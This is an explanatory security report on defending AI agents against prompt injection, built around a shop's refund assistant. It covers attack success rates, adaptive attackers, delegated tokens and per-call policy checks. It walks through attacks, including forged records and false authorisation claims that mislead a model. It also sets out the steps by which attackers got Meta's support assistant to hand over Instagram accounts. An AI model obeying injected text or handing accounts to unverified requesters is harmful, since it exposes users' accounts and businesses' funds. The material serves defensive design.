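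Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from any other developer, and in 24% to 53% against most of the others. Fable 5.1 failed mainly when operating a screen. In tool use, the setting most like the shop's, attackers succeeded in 0.0% of cases even with 15 attempts.

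The companies' models were not tested under quite the same conditions. The Claude models ran with classifiers that could pass a request to an older model, which happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. The other companies' models ran through their public services, with whatever protections those include. Anthropic found that passing requests to the older model made almost no difference to Fable 5.1's rate.

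The choice of attacks made much more difference. The Decoder reported that in an earlier round of the same benchmark, attack success rates after 15 attempts were 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. By September, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rates had risen to 4.8% and 6.5%. The September round also introduced the handovers, but the added attacks probably explain most of the increase.

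TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in August 2026. The October figures for its successor, in Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, correspond to failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. These rates are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in a real deployment.

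In OpenAI's direct tests, the user tries to override instructions that rank above the user's own, so the direct figure is not an estimate for variant A, where the adversary is the customer. A customer who wants an undeserved refund can lie about the facts instead. The automated airline customer that Nakash and colleagues tested against GPT-4o usually succeeded this way.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably do better. But a model can improve against injection and get worse at handling false claims. Although Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, Anthropic's audit found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. A shop whose customers say "your supervisor already approved this" needs to test separately whether its model accepts such claims.

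Progress has not been steady either. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking. It also found no figure in the system cards from Google (for Gemini 3) or Meta. The number for Gemini 3.7 Flash comes from a competitor's report.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks shows how a model handles existing texts. Anthropic warns that good results on such a list can give "a false sense of security". It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), which found that stronger, adaptive attacks get past defences against prompt injection. After the defender has committed to a defence, an adaptive attacker observes how it responds, changes the text and tries again.

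To approximate this, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. It then ran the attacker, without further training, against newer models on the same scenarios, making 200 attempts at each scenario. The probes are Anthropic's filters for injected text. All these runs used the models' extended reasoning.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken at least once |
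|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

In the coding part of the fixed benchmark, attackers beat Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time, even with 15 attempts. The trained attacker succeeded more than 9% of the time with a single attempt. The scenarios differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap, but the low benchmark score did not carry over. Fable 5.1 also did better than Opus 5 on the fixed benchmark but much worse against the trained attacker. Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Fable 5.1, resisted the trained attacker best. Buyers therefore can't rely on the most capable model being the most resistant.

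The probes cut the number of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 18 scenarios.

Anthropic says it deliberately chose these conditions to favor the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know how the target application works, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. Lack of knowledge is a weaker obstacle when the target is a shop's assistant, which will talk to anyone. The buyer of order 1042 can learn its rules and how it usually responds in a few ordinary conversations before attempting an attack.

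### What repetition does to a low rate

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker is more likely than not to succeed at least once within 35 attempts. If the chance is 0.1%, reaching the same odds takes 693 attempts, and 100 attempts produce at least one success about 9.5% of the time. Cutting the success rate to a twentieth therefore means the attacker needs about twenty times as many attempts, which is useful if attempts are slow, expensive or easy to notice.

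The formula overstates the danger when the 2% is an average over cases with different success rates. Suppose a message works 20% of the time on one assistant in ten and never on the other nine. Its average is also 2%, but an attacker who picks one assistant at random and tries 100 times has only about a 10% chance of success.

Gray Swan's results follow this pattern. With probes, 2.05% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken all but about one of the 40 scenarios, but 22 remained unbroken. VentureBeat reports a similar result for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach about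 that rate. With safeguards, the rate over 200 attempts was 57.1%.

An attacker who learns from each refusal has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, so the attempts aren't independent. Attackers can also spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes. If the email has an independent 0.1% chance of working on each one, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. The results would probably be correlated, because the inboxes' assistants may run on the same model, so the email might fail everywhere or work on many inboxes at once.

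A rate limit reduces the number of attempts. If each chat has a 2% chance of success and the shop allows three refund chats per order, the buyer of order 1042 has about a 5.9% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 87% with 100 chats. The limit should apply per order, since a buyer can open a second account or browser window. It works less well in variant B, where an outsider can send tickets from many addresses about many orders. It also doesn't stop a message that works on the first try because somebody perfected it elsewhere, against the same model or another shop. The limit also restricts honest customers whom the assistant wrongly refuses, since they need further attempts too.

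### Attacks outside the laboratory

Almost all these rates come from tests, and there is much less evidence about actual crimes. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. That shows interest and effort, but not how many thefts have succeeded. People have planted text for models to read, such as the hidden requests for good reviews in preprints, but those authors wanted praise rather than money or data.

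The small number of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because misuse of an application's credentials is hard to spot and some victims may not know about it. Criminals may also still find stolen passwords and tokens easier to use, as in the Salesloft thefts.

Researchers also keep finding attacks that injection rates don't measure. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that Manifold Security found in July in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant's extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it doesn't check that the click came from the user. Another extension can forge the click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The request appears to come from the user, so the model's resistance to planted instructions wouldn't help.

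### Whether lower rates are enough

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that models' weakness to prompt injection may never go away completely, and that developers should reduce the risk and limit the harm. Training a model does not guarantee protection the way parameterised queries do against SQL injection. Rescorla writes that no one yet knows how to secure agents completely, and that a model's behaviour becomes untrustworthy once it reads text from any third party.

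The developers mostly don't dispute this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The developers argue that lower rates prevent real losses in the meantime, and they have figures to support this. The Decoder also reported that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In an earlier Anthropic test, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time across 129 browser environments, according to VentureBeat. The two figures may not be comparable, since the earlier attacker adapted as it went and the tests used different safeguards. In its September tests, Anthropic reused browser attacks first generated against the older Opus 4.7, which may be easier for a newer model to resist than attacks written for it. OpenAI says that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. That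 is good news about known attacks, but it makes those tests no longer useful for comparing which model is safer.

The value of a lower success rate depends on the asset. Suppose 1,000 buyers of £80 lamps miss the refund deadline and each tries to trick the assistant into paying in three chats. If each chat independently has a 2% chance of success, the shop pays about 59 wrongful refunds, or £4,700. At 0.1% it pays about three, or £240, and might reasonably write that off. Losses fall almost in proportion to the rate because each success costs £80 and the number of attempts is limited.

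A customer list is different because a single success can expose all of it. If outsiders can make 10,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. To reduce the chance of any success to 1%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about one in a million. A test of 8,000 attempts, the number Gray Swan made against each model in its adaptive test, could not establish a rate that low even if none succeeded.

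## Acting only with the requester's permissions

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over other people's Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant for a password reset and giving their own email address. The reset went to that address, and the attackers didn't need a forged record or hidden text to get it.

### How attackers took over the accounts

Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. It shows the following steps:

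1. The attacker uses a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be in or near the victim's home town.
2. They request a password reset for the victim's account and choose to chat with the support assistant.
3. They ask the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which they control.
4. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address.
5. The attacker uses the code to set a new password and logs in.

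The accounts of the Obama White House and of John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, briefly displayed pro-Iranian images. SecurityWeek also lists the beauty retailer Sephora among the victims. The hackers said they had taken short account names that could be resold for a total of more than half a million dollars.

Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The same day, it switched off the assistant and cancelled the reset links attackers might still have had. It then made affected users pass an extra login check and told them to reset their passwords. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review account recovery on its other platforms.

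The attackers had been active for weeks by then. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* cites a filing in Maine, according to which the first takeovers happened around 17 April and Meta notified 20,225 people. Fewer accounts may have been taken over. Meta calls its count of 37 users in Nebraska an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of the resets, and the same presumably applies to the total.

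Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone, kept the attackers out of accounts that used it. The login system checked the second factor separately, after the assistant had made its mistake. Early reports disagreed about this. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that the new email address allowed the hackers to complete the second step. Meta contradicted this in its letter, and the hackers said their method failed on protected accounts. Engadget corrected *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* on 10 June to explain that attackers could request resets for protected accounts but could not get into them.

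### A deceived model or a missing check

Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick. On this view, the attackers deceived the model. The security company Check Point instead considers the case a failure of authorisation. An assistant can follow its instructions perfectly and still hand over an account if nothing else verifies who is asking. Meta's explanation supports Check Point's view. The company wrote in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and that, because of a bug, separate code did not compare the requested email address with the one on the account.

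The missing check explains more than the model's failure to detect the attackers' lie. The model had little chance of detecting it, because a genuine owner who had lost access to their email would have made the same request from the same town. A stricter model would have turned away some attackers and some owners, whereas comparing the two addresses would have stopped every reset sent to an unfamiliar address. Meta's letter doesn't describe the assistant's instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether a better model would have refused, but the check was necessary either way.

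The simplest fix is to remove the email address from the tool call. The code can look up the address on file and send the link there, as Quarkslab's fixed medical tool can take the patient number from the login session. Anyone may ask Instagram to send a reset link to an account's owner, so a stranger who does so gains nothing.

The more general remedy is for an application to do for each requester only what that requester is allowed to do. The service that carries out the action then needs to know who the requester is, and whether it can tell depends on the credential the application presents.

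### Three credentials an application can present

In the salary example from Siu and colleagues, the assistant could query the personnel database with three kinds of credential.

With a **shared service account**, the assistant's developers have to reproduce the database's rules about who may see what, and one mistake can expose every record. Large security vendors make such mistakes too. In *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, Hartman recounts that in February 2024 two researchers found one in Microsoft Defender for Cloud, which has access to all its customers' cloud accounts. Under certain conditions, the flaw could disclose one customer's security findings to outsiders, and Microsoft rated it critical.

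The assistant could use **the employee's own token** instead. The database would then refuse to show other people's salaries. But the assistant could do anything the employee can, including changing the bank account that receives their pay. *RFC 8693*, the internet standard for exchanging tokens, calls this *impersonation*. The service cannot tell the assistant from the employee within the rights that the token carries.

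A **delegated token** names both. The assistant keeps its own identity, and the token records that it is acting for this employee.

| Credential | Whom the database can identify | What a misled assistant can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The assistant | Everything the assistant may read for anyone |
| Employee's own token | The employee | Everything the employee may do, unless the token is limited |
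| Delegated token | The employee and the assistant | What the token covers and the database allows for this pair |

### A token exchange, step by step

RFC 8693 extends OAuth, a widely used system that lets people give one service access to their account at another. In OAuth, an *authorisation server* issues the tokens. Suppose the employee asks how many days of leave they have left:

1. The employee logs in, and the assistant's code receives a token that represents them.
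2. The code asks the authorisation server for a new token. It proves its own identity and encloses two tokens, a *subject token* for the employee and an *actor token* for the assistant.
3. The request also specifies an *audience*, which is the service that should accept the new token, and a *scope*, which lists the permissions wanted. Here the audience is the personnel database, and the scope is reading leave records.
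4. The server validates both tokens. The employee's token can name a party that may act for them, which helps the server decide whether this assistant qualifies. The server can refuse the request or grant a narrower scope.
5. The server issues a token with the employee as its subject, the assistant as its current actor, and the database as its audience. It also sets an expiry time. In the standard's examples, new tokens last between one minute and one hour.
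6. The code presents the token to the database. The database checks that it is genuine and unexpired, that it was meant for this database, and that it covers leave records. It then decides whether this employee, acting through this assistant, may read the record requested.

The model takes no part in the exchange and never needs to read a token. Its tool call only starts the process.

Jones and colleagues warn that if the server doesn't require the assistant to prove its identity in step 2, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others. They also advise against requesting a token that works at many services, because it carries every requested permission at each of them. For example, a token with read and write permissions for both the calendar and the personnel database lets the assistant change personnel records, even if it only needed to add a meeting to the calendar.

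The standard lets whoever runs the authorisation server decide whether the new token names the actor, and it doesn't require the new token's scope to be narrower than the old one's. The old token also normally stays valid after the exchange. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, April 2026) notes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent the acting agent across different kinds of token. Two companies' systems could therefore both support token exchange and still be unable to interpret each other's delegated tokens.

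### The overlap of two sets of permissions

Let *U* be the set of actions the user may perform, *A* the set the agent may perform, and *T* the set the current task needs. The agent's effective permission should be

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*.

The employee may read their own leave and salary records and change their own bank details. The assistant may read anyone's leave and salary records but may not change anything. *U* and *A* overlap only in reading the employee's own leave and salary records. For the question about leave, *T* excludes salary records, so the assistant may read only the employee's own leave records.

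The assistant should be limited by both the employee's permissions and its own. The employee's permissions keep it from revealing colleagues' salaries. Its own permissions keep it from changing the employee's bank details, even though the employee can do this without the assistant, so an attacker who deceives the model still can't redirect anyone's pay.

Many applications instead give an agent the union of all its tools' permissions. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) describes an agent connected to a file system, a database, a mailbox and a command line. Because nothing limits a task that started with email to the email tools, text in an email can get the agent to run a command.

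A delegated token gives the database both names, but the database still has to work out which permissions they share. If it checks only that the token's scope includes reading salaries, it will return everyone's. Surapani and colleagues point out that a typical OAuth scope, such as permission to read files, doesn't specify which documents the task concerns or who may receive their contents. A newer OAuth extension lets a request describe a specific transaction in more detail, but they argue that the main difficulty, whatever the token's format, is translating a request in ordinary language into a precise set of permissions.

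### Why a service should not forward the token it receives

Suppose the assistant uses one token for both the calendar and the personnel database, and sends it to the calendar service to book a meeting. Anyone who runs that service, or has broken into it, can use the same token to read the employee's salary from the personnel database. This works because most such tokens are *bearer tokens*, which a service accepts from anyone who has them.

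A token whose only audience is the calendar service prevents this, provided that the personnel database checks the audience and rejects the token. If the calendar service needs something from the database, it can ask the authorisation server to exchange the token for a new one. The server can refuse, and any new token it issues can record that the calendar service is acting for the employee.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, requires this separation in its July 2026 rules. The application must specify which server it wants a token for, and each server must check that the tokens it receives were issued for it. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls the forbidden practice *token passthrough*, in which a server accepts a token without this check and passes it on to another service.

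*Delegation Without Trust* says these rules prevent a token from being reused at other servers. However, the rules don't require authority to shrink when one agent gives work to another, and they don't record the chain of agents behind a request.

### Authority that shrinks along a chain of agents

In the invoice attack that Surapani and colleagues describe, the restriction to reading invoices does not carry over from the first agent to the finance agent. If the first agent had been limited to passing on a token for reading invoices, the finance agent could not have used that token to pay anyone.

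Let *C*₀ be the authority in the user's original request and *C*ᵢ the authority available after *i* further steps. Each step should keep or reduce what it received:

*C*₀ ⊇ *C*₁ ⊇ … ⊇ *C*ₙ.

It follows that *C*ₙ ⊆ *C*₀, so the last agent can't do anything the original request didn't permit. Once a permission is dropped, no later agent can have it.

Gallo's *Proof-of-Continuity* also requires each step to provably continue the one before it. This matters because agents often have authority of their own. The finance agent might pay approved suppliers every Friday, so it legitimately has permission to make payments. A payment service that checks only for this permission cannot tell those payments from one caused by an email.

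Gallo proves that no system can have all three of the following:

- authorisation that ignores what caused a request
- agents that have their own authority as well as the authority a request gives them
- safety from confused deputies

The proof compares two actions that use the same permission but have different causes, one legitimate and one not. A service that ignores causes must treat both actions alike, so it either allows the attack or blocks legitimate work. Gallo considers it impractical to take away agents' own authority, and so concludes that the service has to consider the cause.

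Tokens issued under RFC 8693 can record the whole chain of agents, but this doesn't give the service what Gallo wants. The standard requires the receiving service to base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor; earlier actors are "informational only". Because the last service isn't supposed to use the history to correct an overly broad token, the authorisation server has to reduce the authority at each exchange.

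Gallo's model also has to cover actions that agents take on their own behalf. Gallo treats housekeeping, such as Hardy's compiler writing usage statistics, as a separate chain that begins with the program itself. But the model doesn't specify when an agent may start a new chain. If an attacker gets the finance agent to treat a payment requested in an email as part of its Friday work, the payment moves into a chain where payments are allowed. Gallo acknowledges this gap and leaves it to future work.

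### Narrow tokens for single tasks

Semgrep proposes giving agents tokens that work much like Hardy's capabilities. An agent asked to summarise the first quarter's reports would request permission to read that folder for five minutes. The server would issue a token limited to permissions that the server offers, the agent requested, and the owner's policy allows. If the agent handed one report to a sub-agent, it would pass on a narrower token that covers only that file and expires sooner. If a report contained an instruction to delete every file and the agent tried to follow it, the server would refuse because the agent's token permits only reading.

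The agent in this example requests its token before it reads any reports, so their text can't affect the request. Many tasks are less predictable, and an agent that requests permissions as it goes may already have read hostile text. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt can produce a request that is too broad. In that case only the owner's policy limits the token. The user's instructions may not help much, because an instruction like "Triage these tickets" states a goal without listing permitted actions. If the model infers those actions, an adversary may be able to influence which ones it includes.

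Choosing how long a token lasts involves a similar compromise. Surapani and colleagues note that a call that is appropriate as the first step of a task may be inappropriate as the fiftieth, so a token that stays valid after it is needed is a risk. But if users have to renew permissions constantly, they may tire of it and choose an option that approves everything.

*Delegation Without Trust* tests narrowed tokens in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios with 8,100 possible actions. When agents passed along one broad token, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions. When each agent received a token limited to its own task, it could reach 1.5 on average. These results follow from the design, because a broad token permits every action and the tasks averaged 1.5 actions. They show that the software enforced its limits, but not that real tasks can be defined so narrowly. Each check took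 about 2.6 microseconds, so the delay is no reason to skip it. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

### What credential brokers protect

Agents still need a credential to act. A *credential broker* keeps long-lived keys away from the agent and either gives it a short-lived token or makes the call for it, as Anthropic's vault and proxy do.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, software that passes requests to many companies' AI models and therefore often holds keys for several of them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes on PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages. The malicious code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and any secrets in environment variables. It encrypted what it found and sent it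 to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a stolen token that had been exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised earlier. LiteLLM used Trivy to scan its software before release.

A compromised version of LiteLLM was downloaded more than 40,000 times, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). Automated systems may download the same package repeatedly, so this isn't a count of victims. Hartman gives an estimate of 500,000 affected corporate identities, but LiteLLM's own report contains no such figure. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because it specified exact package versions and so didn't install the new ones. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed a malicious version to replace every credential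 on the machine.

None of this required the attackers to deceive a model. A machine with no long-lived keys would have given them much less. Hartman has proposed a broker that works as follows:

1. The agent proves its identity and describes the access it needs, such as reading performance data from a cloud account.
2. One component checks the request against policy. It has no access to any keys.
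3. If the request is acceptable, this component signs an approval.
4. A separate component holds the keys. It can't approve requests, but on receiving a signed approval it creates a token for that one purpose, valid for 60 seconds.
5. The agent uses the token and has to go back to the broker for anything else.

Hartman also binds each token to a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. But in the test of this kind of protection in *Delegation Without Trust*, a stolen token worked if the attacker could also present the identity of the agent it belonged to.

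If policy and keys are kept in separate components, an attacker who takes over the policy component doesn't obtain the keys. But an attacker who can read the keys from the component that stores them can use them without anyone's approval. A broker concentrates valuable credentials in one place, much as LiteLLM did, so its owner has to protect that place especially well.

The broker offers less protection against misuse. An attacker who controls the agent can have it ask the broker for another token in the usual way. The broker approves low-risk requests automatically, so a malicious request that resembles normal work will succeed, while riskier requests need a person's approval. Hartman argues that an attacker who compromises the agent by prompt injection would get a single token that expires in under a minute and could not move on to other services, but this is true only if the attacker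 just copies the token.

The broker also plants fake credentials to expose thieves who try them. But a misled agent that uses only its normal tokens has no reason to try a fake one. In variant A of the refund attack, the support assistant asks for permission to make a refund, which is part of its job, and a token that lasts 60 seconds is enough to send £80 to the buyer's card.

### Requesters who can't prove who they are

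An application can apply the requester's permissions only once it knows who the requester is. Account recovery serves people who can't log in, so it has to make decisions before it can verify their identity in the normal way.

Checking the email address on file would have stopped the Instagram attacks, but it fails some genuine owners. If a thief has broken into an account and replaced the email address, a reset link sent to the address on file goes to the thief. The real owner then has to ask to use a different address, and that request can look exactly like the one the attackers made.

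Such owners already had trouble getting help. A March 2024 letter to Meta, published by the association of US state attorneys general (NAAG, 2024), quotes a business owner whose account was blocked and who had tried and failed to reach the company. Complaints to New York's attorney general about account takeovers on Meta's platforms rose from 73 in 2019 to 783 in 2023. Meta presented the support assistant as a faster and simpler way to recover an account.

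A recovery system therefore needs other evidence. Meta had said that its systems could recognise familiar devices and locations, but a VPN was enough to imitate the location. Better options include checking an identity document, having an employee review the request, or delaying the change and sending a warning to the existing address. A delay would have given many Instagram users time to object, although a thief who controls the existing address could also object when the owner tries to recover the account. Stricter proof stops more thieves but also locks out more owners, so the company should decide which errors it can tolerate rather than leave that decision to a model in a chat.

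### When the victim's permissions are enough

In an indirect injection, the requester is often the victim and already has every permission the attack needs. A delegated token naming both the user and Copilot would not have stopped SearchLeak, because users are allowed to search their own mailboxes.

Limiting an agent's permissions to the task helps in some cases. In an example from Gallo, a user asks an agent to summarise a document that contains hidden instructions to delete files or send out secrets. If the request authorises only the summary, any attempt to follow those instructions is invalid, even though the user could personally do what they say.

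This protection weakens when the task needs the same permissions as the attack. An agent asked to answer the night's email has to read messages and send replies. An adversary can plant a message that tells the agent to copy one customer's details into a reply to another, which uses exactly those permissions. In variant B of the refund attack, the employee and the assistant are both allowed to issue refunds, and handling the morning's tickets includes issuing them, so limiting the assistant to what all three have in common still permits the refund the adversary wants.

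### Why the overlap can't decide order 1042

The shop's customers have no permissions on its payment account, so *U* is empty there. Applied literally, the overlap rule would forbid every refund, including those the shop owes.

The shop could avoid this by adopting Gallo's broader notion of permission and letting each customer cause refunds only on their own orders, which would protect other customers' orders.

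But the buyer of order 1042 is asking for a refund on their own order. The buyer and the assistant both have the permission this rule requires, so variant A still succeeds.

The shop could instead limit the permission to orders no more than 30 days old. The buyer's permission would then have expired after 30 days, but a token that names the buyer, the assistant and the payment service doesn't show this. Gallo's model assumes that such business rules have already been translated into permissions, and treats a translation that allows too much as an error in the owner's policy. To apply the 30-day rule correctly, the shop's code has to look up the order's real date before it attaches the payment key.

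## Checking each action outside the model

The shop's code is the last place the shop can stop the £80 refund on order 1042 before the payment service carries it out. Many applications already have controls there, but these usually limit which tools the model can use rather than what it does with them.

### Choosing tools and approving calls

*Tool exposure* is the choice of which tools a model can call, which developers usually make once, when they set up the application. *Per-call authorisation* is a check, outside the model, of whether the application may carry out a particular call with the values it contains. If the shop's assistant has no refund tool, no message can get it to issue a refund. But a shop that wants its assistant to issue refunds has to give it the tool, and tool exposure then can't separate the refunds the shop owes from those it doesn't.

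The two controls work well together. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools. The owner writes the gateway's rules in Cedar, an open-source permissions language. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway leaves a tool off the agent's list if the rules would refuse every call to it, and checks each call to the remaining tools against the rules.

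### What the June 2026 audit examined

Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, using fixed versions so that others can inspect the same lines. The audit examined whether the code checks a call's actual values against a policy after the model proposes the call and before the tool acts. It also examined whether that check always gives the same answer for the same input, and whether the code refuses the call if the check fails.

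By default, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit don't run a separate security check on each action. LangChain's code extracts a tool name and inputs from the model's output, looks up the name in a table and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but they can't rely on those functions' return values to stop it. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the model receives a message saying so, but nobody gets a security alert. In both frameworks, developers have to build any pause for human approval themselves. Stripe's toolkit lets developers restrict the available actions and the API key's permissions, but it doesn't check the values in a call that stays within those limits.

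These findings concern defaults. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine any company's application or attack a live service, and the audit reports no entry for the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The audit identifies what developers have to add but does not measure how many have failed to add it.

### How ScopeGate decides

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, a program that makes the missing check. It contains no language model. For each proposed call, it does the following:

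1. It looks up the tool in the owner's policy. If the policy doesn't mention the tool, ScopeGate refuses the call.
2. It compares each restricted argument with a list of permitted values. A payout to an unlisted account fails here.
3. If the tool moves money, it checks that the amount is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If a repeat of the call could do harm, it checks that the application has supplied an *idempotency key*, an identifier by which the receiving service can recognise a second copy of the same request.
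5. It allows the call only if every check has succeeded. Any error along the way counts as a refusal.

Step 4 checks only that a key is present. The receiving service still has to detect a repeated request, which it can't do if the application makes a new key for each attempt. ScopeGate protects only the calls that pass through it. If the shop has a second script that holds the same payment key and contacts the payment service directly, ScopeGate doesn't check those requests.

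Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed calls designed to evade its checks. Some had invisible characters or look-alike letters in an account name, and others had misspelled tool names, values of the wrong type or strange amounts. The current version refused all 48. In a second test, a model attacked ScopeGate for 40 rounds, receiving the reason for each refusal before trying again. Of its 40 calls, 29 were unauthorised, and ScopeGate refused them all. Another 9 were malformed, and the remaining 2 were legitimate and went through. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

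The fixed calls exposed a serious bug in an earlier version, whose check against the ceiling let through a special value called NaN, short for "not a number". Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than something is false, so a program that refuses an amount only if it is greater than £100 will accept NaN. The corrected version requires a finite amount between zero and the ceiling, which excludes NaN. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

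These samples are too small to prove that ScopeGate is safe. If it let through one unauthorised call in ten, it would still have about a 5% chance of refusing 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). If it wrongly refused one legitimate call in four, it would still accept ten in a row about 6% of the time. Both figures depend on treating the test calls as a random sample, but an attacker looks for an untested case, as NaN once was.

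A hole in ScopeGate would still be easier to deal with than a weakness in a model. ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call under the same policy, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. If someone finds a call that gets through, a developer can find and fix the faulty line.

### Why the model must not write the rules

If the assistant could add accounts to the list of permitted payouts, an attacker could write a ticket that gets the model to add the attacker's account and then propose a payout to it, which the check would approve. Mellafe Zuvic therefore bars all model output from entering the policy, directly or indirectly, even when developers are writing the policy in advance.

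AWS is less strict and lets a model draft the rules in Cedar from an administrator's description in ordinary language. Software then checks that the draft refers to real tools and parameters, and uses mathematical analysis to find rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict each other. This seems reasonable if the description comes from inside the company and the rules are final before any customer writes to the assistant, because an adversary then can't influence the draft. The analysis can still miss mistakes, such as a refund rule with a limit of 90 days when the shop meant 30.

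Even published examples contain mistakes. AWS's documentation page *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its rule requires an amount below $500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. This mistake does little harm because the customer will probably complain.

The records a rule reads need the same protection as the rule. If the assistant can edit orders, as Tenable's travel agent could, an adversary can get it to change the order date before asking for the refund.

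### A rule that refuses order 1042

A shop might install ScopeGate with a £100 ceiling and a list of valid order numbers. ScopeGate would allow the refund in variant A of the attack, because the refund tool is in the policy, order 1042 is on the list, £80 is below the ceiling, and the code supplies an idempotency key. The policy contains nothing about when the customer bought the lamp. AWS's documentation example would also allow the refund, because its rule checks only the logged-in user's name and the amount.

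Adding a date helps only if the date doesn't come from the model. Another AWS example forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it reads that date from the tool call's input. The same AWS article explains that the model supplies such inputs. Variant A would therefore still work against a 30-day version of the rule. The model has accepted the forged record, so it would enter an order date 12 days ago, and the rule would not block the refund.

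The shop's code should look up the order and the payment itself, before it attaches the key, and allow the refund only if all of the following are true:

1. The order belongs to the customer who is logged in.
2. The shop's own record shows that the customer bought it no more than 30 days ago.
3. The shop has not already refunded it.
4. The money goes back to the original payment method.

The code should also take the amount from the payment record, and it should refuse the action if a lookup fails. The table shows how the rule applies to both variants of the attack.

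| Condition | Source of the fact | Variant A: the buyer's chat | Variant B: an outsider's ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right customer | Login session and order record | Met | Not met, because the sender has not logged in as the buyer |
| Within 30 days | Order record | Not met, at 45 days | Not met, at 45 days |
| Not yet refunded | Payment record | Met | Met |
| Original payment method | Payment record | Met | Not met, because the ticket names a new destination |

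The first condition needs care in variant B, where the person using the assistant is an employee. The shop can require customers to log in before they open a ticket about an order, so the code can compare the sender's account with the buyer's. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* recommends the same kind of check against the Instagram takeovers, using the login session rather than the chat.

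This rule works even if the forged record deceives the model every time, because the code reads the same date from the order system no matter how many chats the buyer opens.

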